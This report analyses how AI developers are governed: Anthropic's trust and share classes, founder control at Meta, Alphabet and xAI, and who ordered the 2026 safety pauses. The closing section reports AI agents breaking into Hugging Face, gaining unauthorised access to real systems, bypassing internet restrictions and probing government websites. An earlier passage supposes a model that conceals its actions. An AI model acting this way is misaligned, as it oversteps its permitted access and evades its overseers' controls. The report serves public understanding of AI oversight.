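Anthropic's safety body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of up to five trustees who elect a majority of the company's board. The trustees hold a single share and have no financial interest in the company's profits. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Since its stock-market listing in November 2026, the seven founders have also held a special share that lets them outvote all other shareholders on most questions, but not on who fills the trust's board seats.

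### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers, including John Morley of Yale Law School and Noah Feldman of Harvard. The lawyers also tested the design for weaknesses.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, in which trustees hold property to serve an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its trustees hold the company's Class T stock to serve the aim in Anthropic's charter, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the designers' legal account, presents the trust as a supplement to Anthropic's status as a public benefit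 corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest but still answer to the ordinary stockholders who elect them. Under the trust, most directors would be chosen by trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Short terms make it easy to replace a poor trustee, but a trustee who presses for an unpopular halt will also need her colleagues' votes within a year to keep her seat.

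The number of directors the trust could elect grew in stages, based on elapsed time and how much money Anthropic had raised, and was to reach a majority of the board within four years. Investors from the 2023 funding round onward got one board seat of their own. Anthropic wanted a gradual start so it could correct mistakes, and because it thought a young company often works best with few people involved in governance.

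The Class T stock also came with "protective provisions", which only require Anthropic to notify the trust of actions that could significantly alter the company. Venture capital investors use the same term for vetoes.

### A majority that lasted about a month

The trust first used its right to appoint a director in 2024, a year later than the original schedule allowed, when the software executive Jay Kreps joined the board.

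The trust may also have been entitled to a board majority well before it got one. An earlier charter set the final stage for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of that charter, pointed to reports that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board had made the determination that month, the final stage would have begun in July 2025. But the eight months could not start until the board did so, which gave the directors who stood to lose their majority control over the timing.

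On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, to the board, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether Anthropic had kept its promise of a trust-elected majority.

Kreps resigned in May, leaving six directors on the board. The trust had chosen three of them: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported on October 7 that the trust had still not filled Kreps's seat.

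The trust's appointees thus went without a working majority for more than four months. They could not have approved a halt in that time without another director's vote. The charter also let the chief executive break ties if he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the *authorized* members of the board, which remains true when one of their seats is empty. Only the trust could have restored the working majority, by choosing a successor.

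The trust has also had vacancies. Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, still serves. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. Paul Christiano, another of the first five, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Shah's fellow trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined. Lichtenberg reports that the fifth seat was empty.

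### Five classes of stock

In September 2026 Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a new share that would give the founders collective voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also combined the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one without changing their power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes the structure that took effect with the offering.

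| Class | Economic rights | Votes | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Public investors, the founders and others |
| N | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund |
| T | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no vote on general matters | The trust, which holds the only share |
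| F | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Founder LLC, the founders' company, which holds the only share |
| E | None | Certain limited matters only | Employees other than the founders |

On a seven-seat board, the trust's share elects four directors. The founders' share decides the other three because it outvotes all the Class A stock combined. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of one vote. The trust can't vote on a merger, and the founders can't vote on who fills the trust's seats.

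The founders' votes no longer depend on how much stock they own. Their September holdings, as listed by Financial Express, total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they could give away 98% and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Issuing more shares wouldn't lower that percentage.

Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority normally decides, though some decisions need more than a majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Dario Amodei therefore can't direct the share alone, but fewer founders are needed to direct it as others leave. Four are enough while all seven remain. If only three were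 left, two could control most of the votes at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

### What the trust and the safety committee can do

The trust has no direct power to halt a release, an internal deployment or a training run. Popular AI reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. When Anthropic announced an earlier trustee, it described the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and company leaders. A trustee who thought a model was dangerous could tell the board, but engineers would not have to act on her opinion.

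The trust's right to be notified could still help it prevent some dangerous acts. Under the charter in force before the offering, Anthropic had to tell the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changed hands. loops presumes that the notice was meant to let the trust act through its directors before the transfer. This could matter a great deal if Anthropic planned to give a model's weights to another company, because no later vote could retrieve them. But neither example covers a training run, or a release in which customers use the model on Anthropic's own systems.

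The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names them but does not describe any power to halt development. The committee has whatever authority the board gives it. The trust's four directors could now pass a resolution requiring the committee's approval to release any frontier model or continue any training run, but a later majority could repeal it.

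With only two members on the committee, the wording of that resolution would matter a lot. Suppose Narasimhan wanted to stop a training run and Liddell didn't. The run would stop if it needed the committee's approval to continue, but it would go on if the committee had to order a halt. A board that wanted caution would require approval to continue and add a third member who understood how models are trained. Narasimhan has relevant experience from leading a company that tests dangerous products before it sells them, but neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher.

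Reuters reports that Anthropic is also putting a founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq allows this because the trust can elect most of the board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" that is exempt from having a fully independent nominating committee. The trustees don't have to accept the committee's candidates, but they work part-time and have no recruiters of their own, so they may find it convenient to do so.

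### If the trust and the founders disagree over a halt

Suppose evaluators find that a model in training has begun to conceal its actions. The trustees want to stop the run, but the founders believe they can fix the problem while training continues.

The trustees first have to persuade the trust's four directors, who must judge the evidence for themselves. If all four agree and every seat is filled, they can outvote the other three directors. The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the four, and enlarging the board wouldn't help them as long as the charter guarantees the trust a majority of the seats, however many there are.

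A vacancy or a single dissenter among the trust's four appointees would defeat the halt. The trust can appoint someone new, but the trustees have to agree on a candidate first, and the training run continues while they decide. With four trustees in office, they might split two against two, and Anthropic has not published how the trust would resolve a tie.

The trust may also have less control over its four seats than it appears to. The prospectus says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, which allows for exceptions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the others. If the founders have a say in that seat, the trust can rely on only three directors of its own choosing and would have to persuade a fourth.

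After losing a board vote, the founders could try to make the halt too damaging to maintain by threatening to leave together. All seven are respected, and they might take many researchers with them, as Sam Altman nearly did at OpenAI. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the founders, because under Anthropic's rules they would eventually lose their special share if five of them left. The trust would then have much more formal power, but over a company that had lost most of the people who built it. The founders might also expect the trustees to back down before that happened.

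The founders might instead want to halt a run that the trust's directors want to continue. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could order the halt immediately, without a board vote. The four directors could instruct him to resume and dismiss him if he refused, but they would need time to find someone to restart a run that the founders considered dangerous. Anthropic's own policy on when to pause would matter more here than the trust. Under this structure, the founders can halt a run fairly easily, but the trust would have much more difficulty making them do so.

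Unlike the trustees, the founders have a financial reason to resist a halt. At the offering price of $83, their stock was worth about $141 billion. If a halt reduced the share price by a tenth, their holdings would fall by $14 billion, although most of that loss would come out of what they have promised to give away. The trustees would lose nothing. This supports the designers' argument for disinterested trustees, but it also means the trustees would be imposing a loss on people who know far more about the model.

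### Can anyone override the trust?

In its first public description of the trust, in 2023, Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The threshold would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic didn't publish the figures, so outsiders could not tell whether an override was practically impossible or required only a few large investors to cooperate.

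The 2024 analysis *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives some details of the trust, based on the charter its author obtained from the State of Delaware. Earlier charters set the threshold for acting against the trust at 75% of the relevant votes, and it later rose to 85%. At 85%, holders of slightly more than 15% of those votes could protect the trust by not taking part. The analysis called finding nothing worse "a small positive update", but concluded that its main concerns about the trust still stood in some form.

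By October 2026 the charter had changed again. loops found no provision in it that would let other shareholders override the trust. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

Unlike loops, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. The two readings are compatible because they concern different documents. loops described the company before the offering and expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the sale. Mowshowitz described the company as it would be afterwards, with two new classes of stock.

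His reading is the better guide to Anthropic today. The other accounts of the prospectus are consistent with it, though none explicitly describes an override. Popular AI says Class E votes on "specified protections", Libnanews says the Class T rights have their own conditions for amendment, and Reuters reports that Anthropic has planned for the possible disappearance of the Class T stock in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Without an override, Delaware's default rules would let the trust's directors refuse to propose a harmful charter amendment and let the trust use its share to vote the amendment down.

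The trust can probably be overruled, but not by public investors or by the founders alone, because other employees hold the deciding votes through Class E. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic allots those votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged most of her stock loses less personally from a halt than one who has kept it, so she may be more willing to support the trustees. But she may also want her charities to receive as much as possible, or have joined Anthropic because she trusted the founders.

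OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, so they threatened to resign. A similar alliance of founders and staff at Anthropic could lawfully overrule the trust without resigning. This would be less destructive, and employees could also side with the trust without risking their jobs. But the trustees would know before they acted that they could lose if most staff wanted to continue training. They would need to convince the staff as well as the directors, possibly with evidence too sensitive to share widely.

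An override might still come too late to save a particular training run. If employees had to vote at a shareholder meeting, the notice period alone would add at least ten days. The delay would hardly matter for a long halt, since the founders could win the vote and restart the work.

### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share begins to expire once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews reports that, under the final prospectus, Anthropic takes back the share without payment after another 450 days, or 540 days in total. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

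Class E ends at the same time, according to Mowshowitz. The trust's share has no expiry date. If it survives, the trust will keep electing most of the board, and Class A stockholders will elect the rest. An override that depended on the founders and employees would presumably disappear with their shares, leaving the trust much more secure than it is now.

The board will then become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. The trust could replace its directors quickly only if the charter preserved its right to remove them without cause.

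Anthropic has also considered what would happen if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to its mission. Its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, Reuters reports. As in any PBC, those provisions would allow a halt but not require one.

This may come too late to affect the most important decisions. The founders are still working together five years after starting the company, and the waiting period would not begin until five of the seven had left. If AI becomes dangerously capable within a few years, as Anthropic expects it may, the trust will face the founders when they have the most power.

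### What Anthropic has not published

Many of the trust's practical powers depend on the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by October. Outsiders don't know how many trustees must agree to replace a director, whether trustees can remove another trustee mid-term, or whether anyone else has a say in choosing trustees. loops presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If that route survived the offering, the trust could be overruled in two ways.

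A separate voting agreement could matter as much. The pre-offering charter implies that the trust is a party to this agreement, which could restrict how the trust appoints directors. For example, if the trust had promised to accept only candidates the founders approve, its four seats would give it far less power. There is no evidence of such a promise, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the agreement.

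The trust agreement also determines who can take the trustees to court. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay, quotes the designers' statement that the agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Those parties are the most likely to lose money in a halt, so although they could sue trustees for exceeding their powers, they would have little reason to sue them for failing to use those powers. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general who represent the public.

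### An experiment with a failsafe

In 2023 Anthropic argued that ordinary company law makes directors answer to stockholders, which works badly when a company's decisions affect many people who have no contract with it. For example, someone harmed by another person's use of an AI model never had the choice, as a customer does, of not buying it. Anthropic intended the trust to make most directors answer to someone who would consider those people.

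Anthropic wanted the trustees to ensure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks and protect those models from theft by foreign governments, even when this meant losing the chance to be first to market. It didn't expect the trustees to intervene in everyday commercial decisions. Choosing the board is a sensible way to influence the leaders' priorities, because directors decide what executives are paid and whether they keep their jobs.

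Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the structure to others. Its experimental status is also the best defence of the failsafe. Trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue a private cause, and without an override nobody could correct them. The owner of Ben & Jerry's changed the rules for the company's self-appointed directors and fought them in court. An agreed procedure with high thresholds for overruling a safety body is preferable to such a dispute.

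Critics reply that a trust which stockholders can overrule may have no real power when it opposes them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this argument when the thresholds were still secret. The new structure partly answers it, because outside investors, the essay's main concern, apparently can't override the trust by themselves. But the founders and employees can, and they run the company the trust is supposed to check.

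The trust's record supports the complaint that it is slow. It appointed its first director late, took until April 2026 to reach a majority, and left a seat empty for months while the company prepared to go public. These delays don't show that the trustees lacked the power to act. They may have been searching carefully, since few people have the right experience and no conflicting business interests. But if the trust needs months to fill a vacancy, it can't rely on replacing directors to stop a training run that will finish in weeks.

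Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The appointments support his view. The first trustees included Christiano, an alignment researcher, but the four in office in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Stubbs has experience of assessing technical evidence through JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. A board that hears from people like these will probably be better run, but it is less clear that they would recognise a misleading safety report or choose directors who would.

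The trustees could compensate by hiring technical staff or asking outside evaluators to brief them. They could also use their one undoubted power, choosing directors, to put an AI safety researcher on the board, where they had a seat available from May. Their choice for that seat will be better evidence of their priorities than anything in the prospectus.

### What investors accepted

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. The trust's and the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, and the structure could prevent a takeover that shareholders would welcome, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The company also told investors that pursuing its public benefit might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit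 reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that the company's decisions might conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years because shareholders with few votes can't easily remove managers who perform badly. The Straits Times cites Meta, which resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. A founder who controls the vote can ignore a safety warning as easily as a demand for profit. Anthropic spreads power among seven people, which reduces this danger if they are willing to disagree with one another.

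Investors keep buying such shares anyway. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while technology companies with a single class of stock have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that unequal votes improve performance, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand them.

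The trust didn't prevent Anthropic from raising a lot of money. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Its shares closed at $88.91 on November 20. Investors may have believed that the trust would seldom cost them anything, or that the founders could overrule it if it did.

The cash would help Anthropic survive a long halt without asking investors for more. But some of its computing suppliers have become larger shareholders. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google to $10 billion, down from $20 billion. Broadcom bought about $1 billion. If a halt lowered the share price, both companies would lose money, and Anthropic would still need their chips to resume.

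## Developers controlled by a founder or a parent company

At Anthropic, the trust and the founders each elect some of the directors. Mark Zuckerberg can elect all of Meta's directors. Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Any safety committee at these companies answers to a board that the founders can replace.

### How 13% of a company becomes 60% of the votes

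Founders usually keep control through high-vote stock, which is common stock that carries several votes per share, most often ten. If a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 87 with one vote each, the founder holds 130 of the 217 votes.

founder's votes = (13 × 10) ÷ (13 × 10 + 87) = 130 ÷ 217 ≈ 60%

This founder keeps a majority of the votes as long as he owns more than one share in eleven, or about 9.1%. High-vote shares normally become one-vote shares when their holder sells them, so he could sell nearly a third of his stake and still win every ordinary vote. Issuing new shares also weakens his control, and 43 more one-vote shares would give the public as many votes as he has.

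Zuckerberg's position is almost identical to the example. On October 1, 2026, he owned 13.4% of Meta and held 60.6% of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of its votes, according to the company's annual report for 2024. Regulatory filings from before SpaceX listed its shares in 2026 show that Elon Musk held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, and The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with him.

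According to Lehot (2026), founder control is greatest on the day a company goes public and shrinks afterward. At Cloudflare, an internet security company, the two founders' share of the votes peaked at 60% in 2021 and fell to 50.3% by June 2026. Anthropic's Class F share avoids this decline because its voting share is fixed at 50.1%.

### Meta's non-voting shares

A company can slow the decline by issuing non-voting stock. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give every shareholder one non-voting Class C share for each share they held. If Zuckerberg sold all of his Class C shares, he would own 6.7% of Meta and still have about 60.6% of the votes. An agreement with the company lets him sell only a fifth of them freely at first. He could make nearly $24 billion by selling that fifth, according to estimates from shareholders' lawsuits cited in Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar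 Scheme*.

Meta says it needs the new stock to pay for AI. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026 and could need to raise hundreds of billions more over several years. A special committee of directors proposed that Zuckerberg's high-vote shares convert to ordinary shares if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. He said he wouldn't support such terms, and the stock plan went ahead without them. Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) reports that ordinary shareholders had no vote because Zuckerberg can approve the plan alone.

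After selling half his stake under the plan, he would lose half as much from a halt that lowered the share price or an accident that ruined the company, but he would still decide which risk to take.

The other shareholders can sue, and they have filed ten lawsuits. The lead plaintiffs, the California teachers' pension fund and the Danish pension group PFA, claim that the board gave in to undue pressure from Zuckerberg, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta has agreed not to issue the new shares before the end of the trial, which begins on April 19, 2027. This also delays a $60 billion share sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

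Earlier challenges had mixed results. Meta abandoned a similar plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Google settled a lawsuit over its own non-voting shares in 2013 and issued them the next year. It later paid their holders $522 million because the shares traded at a discount. These disputes were about money and voting rights, and none gave shareholders a say in what the company built.

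### What the Cloudflare ruling held

Meta's plaintiffs can cite a recent precedent. On October 16, 2026, Vice Chancellor Laster temporarily blocked a plan to keep control of Cloudflare with its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, as Rutz reported in *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* (2026). At past rates, the founders would have lost their majority by December. The plan would have moved most of their voting power into preferred stock with almost no economic value and given every holder of Class A stock new non-voting shares. Two shareholders claimed in June that the founders could then reduce their stake to as little as 2% of the company without losing control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026).

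Delaware judges used to review most deals between a company and its controller for fairness unless both independent directors and the other shareholders had approved them. Since 2025, either approval has been enough to avoid that review, except when the controller is taking the company private, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Corporate Law Reform Fueled by Musk Upheld* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new law in February 2026. Cloudflare had to rely on its directors' approval because holders of less than 18% of the unaffiliated votes supported the plan.

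A committee of three directors had approved it after eighteen meetings. Under the 2025 law, they had to act in good faith and without gross negligence. National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* reports that the company won every argument about the statute except good faith. Laster accepted the board's view that the members were disinterested, although one had attended Prince's wedding and another had taught both founders at Harvard. He also rejected the argument that the law doesn't protect plans to keep a founder in control.

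But he found a reasonable probability that the committee had not acted in good faith. Its members had discussed the plan with the founders on the messaging app Signal, with some messages set to delete after a day, despite a warning to expect a lawsuit. Over dinner in Lisbon, one member assured Prince, without the committee's permission, that the committee would come to accept the founders' position. The committee's next offer disappointed Prince, who sent a string of angry texts, called the member a liar and threatened to resign. A central term of the final deal matched what Prince had said he expected.

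Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld argue in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court* (2026) that Laster stretched the meaning of good faith. Delaware's Supreme Court has defined bad faith as knowingly neglecting one's duties, and they say a founder's temper and a messaging app fall far short of that. Sonnenfeld is not a neutral critic, since he appears to be the expert whom Cloudflare's committee hired knowing that he favoured founder control, but the legal objection is still serious. Laster himself asked the Supreme Court whether the older definition still applies and whether judges should assess directors individually or as a group, according to Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026). Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026) reports that the appeal is on a fast track.

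Even if the ruling survives, it applies to new plans, and founders keep the votes they already have. It makes a plan like Meta's riskier if the committee merely gives the founder what he wants. A safer route is to get the approval of both an independent committee and a majority of unaffiliated votes. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, extended its founder's control this way, and the Court of Chancery dismissed a challenge, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Blesses MFW Process and Dismisses Challenge*.

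Cloudflare's committee had its own lawyers and bankers and the power to say no, but it probably still gave way to the founder. A safety committee that opposed a founder's favourite model would face similar pressure. It would also get less help from the courts, because releasing a model is normally a business decision that judges don't review closely.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

A parent company that owns all of a developer's shares has more control than a founder with 60% of the votes. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made an ethics board a condition of the sale. *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported in 2019 that the two companies had also signed an agreement giving this board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Google did not disclose who sat on the board.

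The founders also wanted a separate legal structure. According to a Wall Street Journal report from May 2021, they negotiated with Google for years, and one of their proposals was a form of company that nonprofits use. They believed no single corporation should control the kind of powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the effort was over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

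Nobody outside the two companies had a legal right to object. DeepMind had no minority shareholders who could sue, and a court would probably have treated Google's refusal as an ordinary business decision. The founders might have been able to enforce the 2014 agreement, but according to *1843* it concerned AGI, which DeepMind had not built. They also depended on Google's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell.

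### xAI gives up its public benefit status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Earlier in 2024, Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission.

Nevada's statute requires a two-thirds vote of each class of shares to end benefit status, so xAI's investors had a legal say in the change. The public had no say, and no attorney general had to review the change, because xAI was not a charity. By contrast, two states reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for a year or more. Delaware abolished its two-thirds requirement in 2020, so a founder with most of the votes can now end a Delaware company's PBC status once the board proposes it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

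SpaceX bought xAI with its own stock in February 2026. Because Musk controlled both companies, shareholders of either could in principle have challenged the price as unfair. xAI no longer had a legal duty to pursue a public benefit, so they could not have challenged the deal for conflicting with one.

### What could bind a controller

A safety body at a founder-controlled company exists only as long as the founder allows it. Suppose Meta's board created a committee that had to approve every release, and the committee rejected a model that Zuckerberg wanted to sell. He could replace the directors, and the new board could abolish the committee. The committee's members would know this and might approve the model to avoid it.

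A charter amendment could protect the committee by giving an independent trust its own class of stock with a veto over releases. The founder would have to vote for the amendment, but afterwards he could not remove the trust's rights without the trust's consent. The amendment would also need to cover mergers and transfers of the business, since a controller with two companies could otherwise move the models to the one without a trust. Zuckerberg's refusal to accept limits that might take effect only after his death suggests that a founder would be hard to persuade.

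A founder can also bind himself by contract. Zuckerberg has promised to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for at least eight years, and has accepted limits on selling his new shares. A similar contract could require a founder to vote for directors chosen by a safety body. But if the only other party is the company he controls, its managers are unlikely to sue him. The safety body would therefore need to be a party to the contract and have enough money to enforce it.

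Only a statute can bind a founder who refuses to agree to any constraints. California's SB 53 applies regardless of who controls the developer, but it enforces safety frameworks that developers write themselves.

### Fast halts and unwilling founders

Supporters of founder control can argue that a committed founder can halt development faster than any committee. A founder who is also chief executive can stop a training run with one instruction, without a vote, and shareholders who dislike the lost revenue can't dismiss him. Staff may also obey him more readily than they would outside directors, judging by how OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023. Meta delayed a model in 2026 over safety and security concerns.

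Nobody can force a controlling founder to halt. His directors can advise him and his employees can resign, but neither can outvote him. His views may also change, or his shares may pass to someone with different views. Without the terms that Meta's committee proposed, Zuckerberg could step down as chief executive and still choose the board that supervised his successor.

Founder control is also less necessary for a halt because the business judgment rule already protects a board that accepts losses for the sake of safety, and a chief executive without a majority of the votes can still order a halt. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Its leaders made both decisions before the founders had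 their special share. High-vote stock would help a cautious founder most if a halt lasted long enough for shareholders to try to replace the board. But if the founder wants to continue development, the same stock prevents other shareholders from replacing the board to stop it.

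## Who ordered the pauses of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all halted or delayed work on AI models for safety reasons in 2026, although their control structures differ greatly. A nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors, a trust and seven founders share control of Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg can outvote everyone else at Meta. In every known case, the company announced the halt as its own decision.

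Most of the halts followed security failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on August 4.

| Developer and date | What stopped | How long | Who announced it | Known role of a safety body |
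|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by workload | OpenAI | OpenAI briefed the SSC on the new controls |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | First customers got access from September 3 | OpenAI | None known |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI and Sam Altman | None known |
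| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | OpenAI | None known |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools | End date unclear | OpenAI | None known |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in November | OpenAI | None known |
| Anthropic, July–August | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Over by August 31 | Anthropic | None known |
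| Anthropic, July–August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 | Anthropic | None known |
| Meta, disclosed in September | Release of a Muse model | Not disclosed | Zuckerberg | None known |

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

On August 7, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government doesn't seem to have asked for the delay.

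Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week training pause, which seems to have ended by then. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). His wording leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

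The largest run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days later, the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

We can learn more about oversight from the restart than from the pause. OpenAI wrote the conditions for resuming during the pause, then decided for itself that it had met them. Not For Private Gain objects that the Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, and that OpenAI improvised them instead. OpenAI had promised in August to update the framework, and its new rules are stricter than its old ones. But managers who have lost weeks of training have a strong reason to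 judge their own safeguards adequate, and OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone outside management had to agree.

These halts were expensive but affordable. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the first customers got access to Astra from September 3. That was less than four weeks after the slowdown began, which is too short a delay to show how OpenAI would behave if a halt let a rival overtake it.

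In late September OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The report attributes the pause to an agent that had got around its internet restrictions on September 20. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It isn't clear whether the pause had ended by December. ITPro reported in November that the evaluator METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so some large-scale training had probably resumed or was about to.

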